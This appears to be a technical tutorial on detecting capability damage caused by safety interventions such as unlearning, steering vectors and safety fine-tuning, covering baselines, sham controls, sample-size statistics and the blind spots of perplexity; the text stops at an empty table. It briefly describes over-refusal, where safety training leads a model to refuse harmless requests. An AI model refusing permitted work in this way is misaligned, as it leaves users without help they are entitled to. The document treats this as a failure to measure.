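# Measuring capability damage from safety interventions with weak automatic metrics

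## What capability damage is and how safety interventions cause it

Developers often change a language model after its main training to make it safer. They may want it to forget how to culture a pathogen, stop flattering users, or refuse to help with fraud. These changes, called safety interventions, are each meant to alter one thing about the model without affecting its other abilities, but often something else changes too. Capability damage is an unintended loss of ability caused by a safety intervention. It is easy to miss because a model has far more abilities than anyone has time to test.

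In a typical case, the modified model does better than the original on the test used to measure the hazard. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, has barely changed, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 school and professional subjects, has fallen by a point. Those last two results may be the only evidence of whether the model is still as capable as it was. How informative they are depends on the kind of damage the intervention tends to do, which follows fairly directly from how the intervention works.

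### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge of a subject without training the whole model again. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compare twelve methods and write their common goal as one sum:

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here θ is the model's weights. The forget term is computed on a forget set of text about the unwanted subject. The retain term is computed on a retain set of harmless text, on which the model should behave as before, and λ sets how much the retain term counts. The methods differ mostly in the forget term.

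Gradient ascent is the oldest idea. Ordinary training makes the training text more probable, so gradient ascent runs the same procedure backwards on the forget set. If π(y|x) is the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x, the loss is

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

This quantity is a logarithm, so it can fall without limit, and the updates do not shrink once the model has stopped giving the answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model's general usefulness drops quickly towards zero and its output turns into gibberish. They tested this on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model has to forget some of 200 invented authors. When the task was to forget just two of them, gradient ascent's forgetting was best at the sixth update and then became drastically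 worse.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is their repair. It borrows from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and keeps only the worse half:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{orig}}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The original model supplies π_orig, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied, for each example, by a weight

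$$w = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{orig}}^{\beta}}$$

which starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less probable. Suppose an answer has fallen to a hundredth of its old probability. With β = 1 the weight is about 0.02, so the example has almost stopped pushing. With β = 0.1 it is still about 0.77, and as β approaches zero the method turns back into gradient ascent. For a simple logistic classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the drift away from the starting weights grows linearly with the number of updates under gradient ascent and only logarithmically under NPO. That is much slower, but it is still drift, and Fan and colleagues got malformed text out of a model after NPO.

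Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the output probabilities alone and works on activations, the vectors of numbers that a model passes from layer to layer. Write h(x) for the activations at one chosen layer:

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\right\|^2 + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{orig}}(x)\right\|^2$$

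Training pushes the activations on forget text towards a random vector u, scaled by a constant c, and keeps the activations on retain text where they were. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, along with the 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security that most work on unlearning hazardous knowledge now uses. An early version, CUT, instead pushed activations towards a direction computed by subtracting the activations for "You are an expert at" some topic from those for "You are a novice at" it.

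The retain set largely explains where the damage from unlearning falls. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia text, which preserves general language but does not mark the boundary between hazardous and introductory virology. The damage therefore falls on adjacent knowledge, which is harmless but close in subject to what the developers removed. In their test of CUT on a 7-billion-parameter model, the overall MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, while scores on the virology and computer security sections dropped sharply. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) suggests that this happens because RMU and related methods alter activations without regard to which features they disturb, even though different pieces of knowledge share overlapping parts of the activation space.

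Training to decline is the plainest method of the lot. The developer pairs each forget-set question with a reply such as "I don't know" and trains on those pairs in the ordinary way:

$$L_{\text{decline}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{decline}}|x)\right]$$

A variant uses preference training, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the true answer as the rejected one. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained in either way also tended to say "I don't know" to commonsense questions.

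### Steering

Steering does not touch the weights. While the model is running, the developer adds a vector to its activations at one or more layers:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The vector v represents a behaviour, and the multiplier α is the steering strength. A common way to get v is to run the model on texts that show the behaviour and texts that do not, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. More elaborate methods train v or vary the strength from token to token.

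Steering is attractive because its strength can be adjusted by changing α. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of controlling a model, most of them forms of steering, and found that the intended effect and the side effects generally increase together as the strength increases. This is roughly what we would expect from the formula. Basic steering adds the same vector regardless of the prompt, and when α is large, αv can be much larger than h, so later layers receive activations unlike those they were trained on. Directions for different concepts also overlap, so steering along one can also shift the activations along others.

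Fluency and relevance (whether the reply addresses the question) are often the first to suffer. Yang and colleagues saw both decline further on prompts unlike those used to build the vector, even where the intended effect persisted. A developer who tunes α on one kind of prompt may well see only the mildest damage.

### Safety fine-tuning

Safety fine-tuning changes the weights so that the model gives safe answers. In the supervised form, the developer collects prompts, many of them harmful, writes or selects a safe answer to each, and minimises

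$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}|x)\right]$$

This is the formula for training to decline with different data in it. The target is now a way of behaving across all subjects, where unlearning aims at one body of knowledge. Reinforcement learning reaches for the same end without fixed answers:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A reward model or a simple rule gives each answer a score.
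3. An update makes the high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model.
4. The cycle starts again with the updated model.

One form of capability damage is over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests. Harmless prompts can resemble harmful ones, as when a programmer asks how to kill a process. If the training data contain few such prompts, training rarely penalizes the model for refusing them.

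Safety interventions can also damage a model's ability to reason at length. Current reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and much of their strength in mathematics and programming comes from those steps. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) devotes part of its safety chapter to the "safety tax", the field's name for the loss of reasoning ability caused by safety training. One plausible cause is training data in which the safe answers are short and go straight to a refusal, which trains the model to reason less. A reward that gives the whole output a single score may not correct this, since a refusal after two lines of reasoning can score as high as one after two pages.

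### Intended loss and capability damage

Some of the capabilities a model loses are ones the safety intervention was meant to remove. One example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in October 2026. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, which would let anyone run and alter it, and did not want the release to push the limits of hacking ability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company saw the model get better at breaking into software as training scaled up. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, and removed both. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (AsiaOne, 2026) adds that the company kept the model's general coding skills.

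Moonshot then measured the effect on an internal test built from recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. Because this 9.5-point drop was intended, it is a measure of whether the intervention worked, not of capability damage.

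Unlearning, steering and safety fine-tuning alter a finished model, whereas Moonshot removed security data during training and compared two separately trained versions. The loss is calculated the same way, though, and the result depends heavily on the baseline. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved only 33.3% of the hacking tasks. Compared with K3, the new model gained almost 48 points, which hides the intended loss. The same comparison could also hide capability damage. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives 61.2% on an in-house test of long coding tasks, against 55.95% for K3, but K3.1 Pro also had far more training of other kinds. Measuring the damage requires comparing 61.2% with the score of the version that kept its security data.

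The boundary between intended loss and damage is partly a choice that developers have to make. Li and colleagues point out that knowledge of computer security serves defenders as well as attackers, so removing it may hurt both. An engineer who wanted K3.1 Pro to audit old code could fairly call some of the 9.5-point loss damage. Developers should write down which losses they intend before they see the scores, because otherwise they can relabel any awkward drop as intended.

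### Lost ability and hidden ability

A low score is also ambiguous because the model may have lost the ability, or may still have it and not show it. In training to decline, the forget term falls whenever "I don't know" becomes more probable, whether or not the knowledge needed to answer is still in the weights. Steering can only suppress an ability, because removing the vector fully restores the original model.

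Li and colleagues worried that a model might keep its hazardous knowledge after unlearning and just refuse to answer. So they trained linear probes, a very simple kind of classifier, to pick the right answer from the modified model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance. This is decent evidence that the model lost the knowledge, although a failed probe shows only that a very simple classifier could not extract it.

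A safety intervention may hide a capability without removing it. Dangerous knowledge that is only hidden remains a risk, because someone with the right prompt or a little further training may get it out. Hiding a harmless ability does less damage than removing it, because a better prompt may bring it back, but users who do not know that prompt are no better off than if the ability were gone.

### Why researchers reach for cheap metrics

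Answering the opening question thoroughly requires having people read the model's replies, testing it on long tasks in many subjects, and making serious attempts to draw out abilities that it does not readily show. This is expensive and slow, and there is usually more than one model to test. For NPO, Fan and colleagues searched over the learning rate, the retain weight λ and the constant β. Trying four values of each would produce 64 modified models for that one method. When to stop training also matters. Zhang and colleagues could find no pattern in the best stopping point for gradient ascent, and on their smallest task they scored the model after every update.

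Steering adds further work because each vector needs testing at several strengths. Yang and colleagues ran MMLU and two other tests that take little compute on all 500 of the concepts they steered towards. They ran competition mathematics, instruction following and two further tests on only 50, because these take more compute. A researcher can score a multiple-choice question by running the model once and checking which of four letters it makes most probable, whereas a mathematics problem requires the model to write out a solution token by token.

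Most comparisons rely on weak automatic metrics, which are scores that are quick to compute and stand in for ability without testing it broadly. There are three kinds. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token that a language model assigns to a text. Embedding similarity measures how close two texts, or two sets of texts, are after a model has turned them into vectors. A narrow benchmark is a fixed test of one skill or one answer format. MMLU is the usual choice, though sometimes only part of it is used. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), for example, tested what the model had retained on a subset of MMLU questions.

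## How to set up the comparison

Every check for capability damage compares the original model's score with the modified model's. Even with a good metric, the difference can mislead, for example because the two models ran under different settings or the test had too few questions to reveal the loss. Researchers have to deal with most of these problems before computing any scores.

### Baseline and settings

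The baseline should be the model immediately before the intervention. The comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with K3 showed that an older model is not an adequate substitute. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five datasets and compared each fine-tuned model with its unmodified version on every metric.

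Running the original model again is also better than copying its score from a published table, because scoring choices can change the score more than the damage does. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule that picks the final answer out of a model's output, and the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, went from 23.2% to 56.6%. Both models therefore need the same questions, prompts, scoring rule, software and hardware. Singh also found public leaderboard entries in which a compressed model and its baseline had answered different questions.

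Decoding settings have to match too, especially temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against setting it to zero to remove noise, as many researchers do, unless zero is the setting of interest. If the model's chance of answering correctly on a true/false test is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, the variance between questions is 1/12. At temperature zero, every chance rounds to 0 or 1 and the variance triples to 1/4, which repeated sampling can't reduce. Rounding can also hide damage. If the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the model still gets the question right every time at temperature zero.

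The last thing to settle is the largest acceptable loss, or margin. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, set margins of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points for steering. This is rare in related work. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found none that stated a margin in advance. (Compression makes a model cheaper to run and should leave its abilities alone, so it raises the same statistical problem, and much of the best current guidance comes from there.)

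### Running the original model twice

A model's benchmark scores can change even when the model itself does not. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model twice with the same command on 25,282 questions, and 1.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Changing the software, the number of chips or the type of chip raised that share to between 2.4% and 2.8%. This happens because computers add long lists of numbers in slightly different orders, and the small rounding differences build up. Overall accuracy barely changed, but using a different type of chip was enough to raise the score on one of the six benchmarks by 0.53 points.

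Random sampling adds far more noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) sampled a 7-billion-parameter model twice at temperature 0.7 on 40 hard mathematics and programming problems. Only 31 problems had the same outcome, solved or unsolved, in both runs. Someone who had run the original model once and then saw a modified model differ on nine problems might well have blamed the intervention.

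Kaplan's remedy is to sample the original model twice on every prompt and compare the modified model with the average of the two. The difference between the two original samples should be zero on average, and its spread measures the noise. Kaplan also ran the original model with an acceleration method that in theory leaves its output distribution unchanged, which exposed two bugs that would otherwise have looked like losses of quality. For steering, the natural equivalent is a run with the steering code switched on and α set to zero. These checks test whether the comparison shows no difference when nothing has changed, and deliberately introducing a known loss tests whether it can detect damage.

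### Sham controls

A sham control, like a placebo, is an intervention of the same kind and size as the real one but without the active ingredient. For steering, the simplest sham is a random vector of the same length as the real one, added at the same layer. If it lowers the score as much as the real vector does, the loss probably comes from pushing the activations that hard in any direction, and finding a cleaner vector will not help much. A loss that appears only with the real vector suggests that the cause is what that vector represents.

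Random vectors are a lenient control, though. The Llama models that Raj steered have 4,096 numbers in each activation vector, and in a space that large a random direction is almost at right angles to nearly everything the model uses. Later layers may simply not react to it. Raj therefore added two more shams:

- A label-shuffled vector comes from the same examples and the same averaging, after the researcher has mixed up which examples show the behaviour. The random control that Yang and colleagues used is of this type. It rules out the examples and the procedure as the cause.
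- A KL-matched vector disturbs the model's output probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does. (KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) It rules out the explanation that any equally disruptive vector would do the same.

The real vectors changed the target behaviours substantially more than any sham did, which is evidence about the intended effect. To learn about damage, a researcher would also run the capability tests on the shams.

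For unlearning and safety fine-tuning, the sham is to train the original model on neutral data for the same number of steps and at the same learning rate. This separates the effect of the safety data from the effect of further training, which can reduce some abilities whatever the data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used a similar design, with correct medical advice as the control for subtly harmful medical advice. The harmful advice shifted the models' behaviour far more, so fine-tuning on medical text could not alone explain the shift.

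If two methods are trained for different numbers of steps, much of the difference in their scores can come from the extra training. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) proposes a training term that pushes a model's representations of forget-set text away from those of retain-set text. In one experiment, they trained with this term for five passes through the data and then ran SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, for the usual ten. A combined score for forgetting and retained ability rose from 0.688 to 0.771. But SimNPO alone reached 0.734 when given all fifteen passes, so more than half of the apparent gain came from longer training.

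A sham intervention, such as neutral training, helps explain a loss but doesn't make it acceptable. If neutral training lowers the score by two points and safety training lowers it by two and a half, users of the safety-trained model still lose two and a half points.

### How many questions the test needs

Miller suggests treating benchmark questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The score on the sample then has a standard error, which is roughly how far it tends to be from the score on the whole pool. The standard error depends on how the researcher compares the models.

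An unpaired test uses only the two overall scores. If a model has accuracy a on N questions, the variance of its score is a(1 − a)/N. Treating the two models' scores as independent, with accuracies close to a, means adding two such variances:

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{2a(1-a)}{N}}$$

A paired test compares the two models question by question. Write d = 1 where the original was right and the modified model is wrong, d = −1 for the reverse, and d = 0 where nothing changed. The average of d is the drop in accuracy, δ. Let p be the share of questions on which correctness flips in either direction. Since d² is 1 on those questions and 0 on the rest, the variance of d is p − δ². For a small drop δ² is negligible, which leaves

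$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{p}{N}}$$

Testing at the 5% level means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference. In the usual two-sided test, an observed drop counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Power is the chance of detecting a real drop. For 80% power the true drop has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that line, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. So δ must equal 2.80 standard errors, and solving for N gives

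$$N_{\text{paired}} = \frac{2.80^2\,p}{\delta^2} \qquad N_{\text{unpaired}} = \frac{2.80^2 \times 2a(1-a)}{\delta^2}$$

Suppose 10% of answers change between correct and incorrect, and the true drop in accuracy is one percentage point. The paired test needs 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.0001 = 7,840 questions. At 60% accuracy, the unpaired test needs 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.0001, or about 37,600 questions for each model.

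Counting the questions that flip is an easy way to check the paired result. Out of 7,840 questions, 784 flip. A one-point drop means that about 431 go from right to wrong and 353 go from wrong to right, a gap of 78. If each flip were a fair coin toss, the gap would have a standard deviation of √784 = 28, so a gap of 78 is about 2.8 standard deviations. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses this idea and ignores every question on which the models agree. Kübler and colleagues recommend a one-sided version because only losses matter here. This replaces the critical value of 1.96 with 1.645 and lowers the requirement to about 6,180 questions.

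Turned round, the same formulas give the smallest detectable loss for a test of a given size, in percentage points:

| Questions | Paired, 10% of answers flip | Unpaired, 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 164 | 6.9 | 15.1 |
| 500 | 4.0 | 8.7 |
| 1,500 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| 7,840 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 14,042 (all of MMLU) | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The 10% flip rate is an assumption, and a researcher should replace it with the rate measured in a pilot run. Among compressed models, Singh found a median flip rate of 14% on MMLU and 4.8% on GPQA, a much harder set of science questions. MMLU therefore needs almost three times as many questions as GPQA for the same precision.

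When the benchmark is small and fixed, averaging several sampled answers to each question makes smaller losses detectable. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest detectable loss from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems. For typical pairs of models, an observed difference has to reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test, 8 in a paired test, and only 2 to 4 in a paired test with averaging.

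Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping questions that never flip when the original model answers them repeatedly. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, this removed nearly half the questions but kept about 86% of the flips that one compression method caused. Dropping them seems riskier for unlearning, which may well destroy facts that the original model always got right.

Related questions make a test look more informative than it is. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, so DROP is about as informative as a test of 1,000 unrelated questions.

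### A drop of six problems

Tang and Khanna also checked whether their training term harmed general ability. Of their 13 measures, HumanEval fell the most, from 0.4512 (74 problems solved) to 0.4146 (68 solved), a drop of 0.037 or 0.67 standard errors. Every difference that had a standard error was within 1.2 standard errors of zero, so they concluded that the term had preserved capability. They were even-handed in declining to claim the small gains as improvements and in pointing out that a coding test three times as large had changed by only 0.006.

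HumanEval showed no significant drop, but this is very weak evidence that coding ability survived. The standard error, which matches the unpaired formula, is about 5.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a 14-point loss to a 7-point gain. The smallest detectable loss is about 15 points, a third of everything the model could solve, so a smaller drop could easily have gone unnoticed.

A paired test might have settled the matter, but it requires the result for each problem. If six problems went from right to wrong and none went the other way, the exact two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.03, which is significant. If eleven went from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, the two scores are the same, but the p-value is 0.21. Tang and Khanna also compared SimNPO with SimNPO plus their new term, so the table cannot show how much unlearning itself reduced capability relative to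 the original model.

### Reversing the burden of proof

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that there is no loss, and drops the assumption only if the evidence is strong. This rewards weak tests, since the fewer questions a researcher asks, the likelier the modified model is to pass. A non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the loss is at least as large as the margin m. The modified model passes only if

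$$\hat{\delta} + 1.645 \times SE < m$$

where δ̂ is the observed drop. For the HumanEval result the left side is 3.7 + 9.0 = 12.7 points, so the data would support only a claim that the loss is smaller than about 13 points. Asking fewer questions now makes it harder to pass.

If the intervention causes no loss, 80% power requires about 6.18p/m² questions, where p is the share of answers that flip and m is the margin. If 10% of answers flip, that is 6,180 questions for a one-point margin and about 690 for a three-point margin. If the true loss is half the margin, the requirement quadruples. Singh's tables for common benchmarks use this formula and list 2,164 questions for MMLU at a two-point margin. Singh presents these figures for equivalence tests, but those tests must rule out gains as well as losses and need about 1.4 times as many questions. The figures are correct for tests of capability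 damage, where only losses count.

Raj applied the same logic to steering. A steering strength was acceptable only if the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy stayed within the margin on each of three benchmarks. Raj then froze the setting and tested it on fresh questions, a sensible precaution because a setting can pass the first time by luck. At the one-point margin, only 37.5% of the settings passed again and kept their intended effect, compared with 72.7% at three points. The low figure may be due as much to the size of the test as to real damage. With 1,500 questions and 10% of answers flipping, even a harmless vector meets a one-point margin only if it happens to score above the original.

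Researchers have to set the margin before seeing the results because it is easy to adjust afterwards. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), a study of compressed programming models, used a three-point margin on 542 tasks and acknowledges that its authors picked the margin after seeing the data. At two model sizes the p-value was 0.051, just short of a pass at the 5% level, and a slightly wider margin would have made both pass.

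A difference can also be statistically significant but acceptable. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant gaps between the two languages for four models, but the largest was 4.8 points, within the ten-point margin. Stating the margin lets readers judge whether ten points is reasonable. Singh also recommends reporting the flip rate and the required sample size, and releasing the result for every question.

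### Many benchmarks at once

With 13 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 49%. A common remedy is Holm's correction, in which the researcher ranks the p-values and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/13, the next below 0.05/12, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The correction can change conclusions substantially. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such comparisons, reanalysed a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction. But stricter thresholds also make real damage harder to detect. Achieving 80% power at the 0.05/13 threshold takes nearly 1.8 times as many questions as at 0.05, which is a good reason to name a few main benchmarks in advance.

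Non-inferiority tests have the reverse problem of too many false failures. The claim that no benchmark score fell by more than the margin requires every test to pass, so it needs no correction for false passes. But if each of 13 independent tests has 80% power, a harmless intervention passes all of them only about 5% of the time.

Averaging the benchmarks avoids these complications, but it can hide the damage the researcher is looking for. If one of 13 benchmarks falls by 13 points and the rest do not change, the average falls by one. In Kaplan's study of ways to make models cheaper to run, one method lowered scores on a seven-point quality scale by 0.7 points for English prose and 2.5 points for multi-step mathematics, where the number of correct solutions fell from 19 of 27 to 6. In a preliminary run for the study of harmful advice, Kaplan found that the overall score across seven kinds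 of behaviour did not change, although two of the seven had clearly shifted.

Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine benchmarks, along with a script for the LM Evaluation Harness, the widely used testing software that Tang and Khanna also ran. The pooled test adds up the flips from all benchmarks and works best when the damage is spread evenly. The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the most significant loss and simulates coin tosses to estimate how often chance alone would produce one as extreme. Fisher's method combines the separate p-values and falls between the two. For one lightly compressed Llama model, overall accuracy fell by 0.11 points and the pooled test was not significant (p = 0.21), but the max-drop test gave p = 0.014. Since they ran three tests on each of many models, one such result could still be chance, and the obvious next step would be to rerun the benchmark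 responsible with more questions.

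## What perplexity measures and what it misses

A benchmark may need thousands of questions to reveal a one-point drop in score. Perplexity uses a measurement at every token, so a few hundred paragraphs of ordinary text usually give a stable number, and nobody has to write questions or mark answers. Interpreting a change in that number is harder.

### The calculation

The negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a token is known as the surprise at that token. For a text of N tokens, perplexity is

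$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2. The surprises are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 1.61 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Their average is 1.50, and the exponential of that average is the perplexity, about 4.47. A model that spread its probability evenly over 4.47 tokens at every step would get the same score. Lower values mean better prediction, and the minimum is 1.

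Perplexity over several texts depends on the order of averaging. *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) computes a perplexity for each text and averages those, while *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) averages the surprise over all tokens and then takes the exponential. For two equally long texts with average surprises of 2 and 4 nats, the first method gives 31.0 and the second gives 20.1. Either method works if it is used for both models, but averaging the perplexities gives more weight to a few texts on which the model's predictions are badly damaged.

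Perplexities from different model families are not comparable, as *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) warns, partly because each family tokenizes text differently. If two models each have a total surprise of 300 nats on the same page, but one splits the page into 150 tokens and the other into 100, their perplexities are 7.4 and 20.1. The original and modified model normally share a tokenizer, so this difference doesn't affect comparisons between them.

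### One name, two measurements

Researchers use the word perplexity for two quite different checks:

- **Fixed-text perplexity.** The original and the modified model both predict the same human-written text, often Wikipedia articles.
- **Output perplexity.** The modified model writes its own text, and a separate reference model supplies the probabilities. The usual choice is still GPT-2-large, an OpenAI model from 2019 with under a billion parameters.

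Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show how differently the two behave. Let P be the distribution of human text, M the model under test and R the reference model. For texts of L tokens,

$$L \ln \text{PPL}_{\text{fixed}} = H(P) + D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)$$

$$L \ln \text{PPL}_{\text{output}} = H(M) + D_{\text{KL}}(M\,\|\,R)$$

H is entropy, which measures how varied the texts from a source are, and the second term in each line is a KL divergence. With fixed text, H(P) is the same for the original and the modified model, so any difference in score comes from how well each predicts the text. With output perplexity, the entropy is that of the model under test, so the score can improve when the model's writing becomes less varied, even if its quality does not improve. Franca and Tong prove that a generator gets the best possible score by always writing the single text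 that has the highest probability under the reference model.

A model that answers every request with the same stock refusal has close to optimal output perplexity, because a stock refusal is fluent, common English. Output perplexity could therefore improve as a safety intervention makes over-refusal worse.

Fixed-text perplexity can also rise for reasons other than lost ability. *Automatic Question & Answer Generation Using Generative Large Language Model (LLM)* (2025) lists the perplexity of Meta's Llama 2 models on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles. The chat versions have 28% to 30% higher perplexity than the base versions. It is more likely that chat training moved probability away from encyclopedia prose and towards the way an assistant talks than that it destroyed over a quarter of the models' abilities. Safety fine-tuning may well cause the same shift.

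The measured damage also depends on which text is used. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) made the multilingual model Aya-Expanse 8B forget two of TOFU's invented authors, working in one language at a time. They then measured its perplexity on web text in ten languages. The average rise was between 0.55 and 1.44, depending on the language of unlearning. In four of the ten cases, perplexity rose most in a language other than the one used for unlearning. Unlearning in English, for example, raised it most in Indonesian, so a check on English text alone would have missed the largest rise. These are absolute rises, which tend to be larger where perplexity was high to begin with, so ratios would have been a fairer comparison.

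### What the average hides

Suppose a modified model has lost one fact, and the figure that states it in a 200-token passage is now 20 times less probable than before. This adds ln 20, or about 3 nats, to the loss at that token, which averages to 0.015 nats per token over the passage. Perplexity rises by a factor of e^0.015, or about 1.5%, for example from 8.00 to 8.12. A harmless change of style spread over all 200 tokens could produce the same rise. The same arithmetic applies to output perplexity when a model writes a 200-token answer with one wrong figure and the reference model assigns that figure a log-probability 3 nats lower than the right one.

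Perplexity can also miss damage to long chains of reasoning. In the fixed-text check, the model predicts each token from the correct human-written text before it, so an early mistake doesn't affect later predictions. For a 200-token solution in which every token has to be right, a model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.999 has an 82% chance of writing the whole solution correctly. At 0.995, the chance falls to 37%, but perplexity on the solution rises by only 0.4%.

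Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, turned the point about averaging into a proof. It covers a wide class of transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, and uses the simple task of copying a string of bits. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the model copies some very long string correctly and with high confidence.
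2. Change one bit of the input. One token among so many has little influence, so the model's output probabilities barely move.
3. The model therefore writes out the old string and gets the changed bit wrong.
4. Now compute its perplexity on the correct answer. Only one token is very surprising, and its share of the average shrinks as the string gets longer.

So for any string that the model copies with near certainty, there is another that it copies wrongly with a perplexity close to the minimum. Veličković and colleagues saw the same trend, with some noise, when they asked Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to copy a row of zeros ending in a one. Copying bits is an artificial task, but it is similar to copying a long account number or a line of code.

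Perplexity also mixes up accuracy and confidence. Take a set of yes/no questions on which a model has accuracy a and always gives its chosen answer the same probability c. Then

$$\ln \text{PPL} = -a \ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

An intervention that changes a model's confidence can move perplexity in either direction without a matching change in accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.6 has a perplexity of 1.74. If an intervention lowers its accuracy to 85% and raises its confidence to 0.9, perplexity falls to 1.54, which looks like an improvement. If the intervention instead raises accuracy to 92% and confidence to 0.999, perplexity rises very slightly, because each confident error adds almost 7 nats to the total loss.

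### Errors that the reference model doesn't recognise

In the 200-token answer, a wrong figure added 3 nats of loss because the reference model gave it a twentieth of the probability of the right one. This penalty depends on the reference model having learned the right figure. Suppose an unlearned model writes that ethanol boils at 87 °C, when the true figure is 78 °C. If GPT-2 gives both numbers about the same probability, the error barely changes perplexity. If the wrong number is more common in web text, the error even lowers perplexity.

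A small reference model can detect broken grammar, random tokens and odd word choices because it has learned what ordinary text looks like. It is much worse at detecting a wrong drug dose or a subtle bug in a program, the kinds of errors we would expect from a capable model that has lost some specialised knowledge. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) calls perplexity "a very loose predictor of practical performance at best", since a model can be confident in a nonsensical answer.

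Fixed-text perplexity does better here. The text contains the right figure, so perplexity rises if the modified model no longer predicts it, although averaging over the other tokens dilutes the increase. The researcher can reduce this dilution by scoring only the tokens that state the fact.

### The 2022 stress tests

The classic tests of output perplexity predate most work on unlearning. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made deliberately bad versions of 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs of roughly 256 tokens each. A metric failed their test if it scored the bad text at least as well as the real text.

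For one test they collected the most frequent three-word and four-word sequences in Wikipedia articles, drew from them at random and strung the results together. The output reads like "in the middle of the site of the the course of the". GPT-2-large gave these perplexities:

| Text | Four-word sequences | Three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
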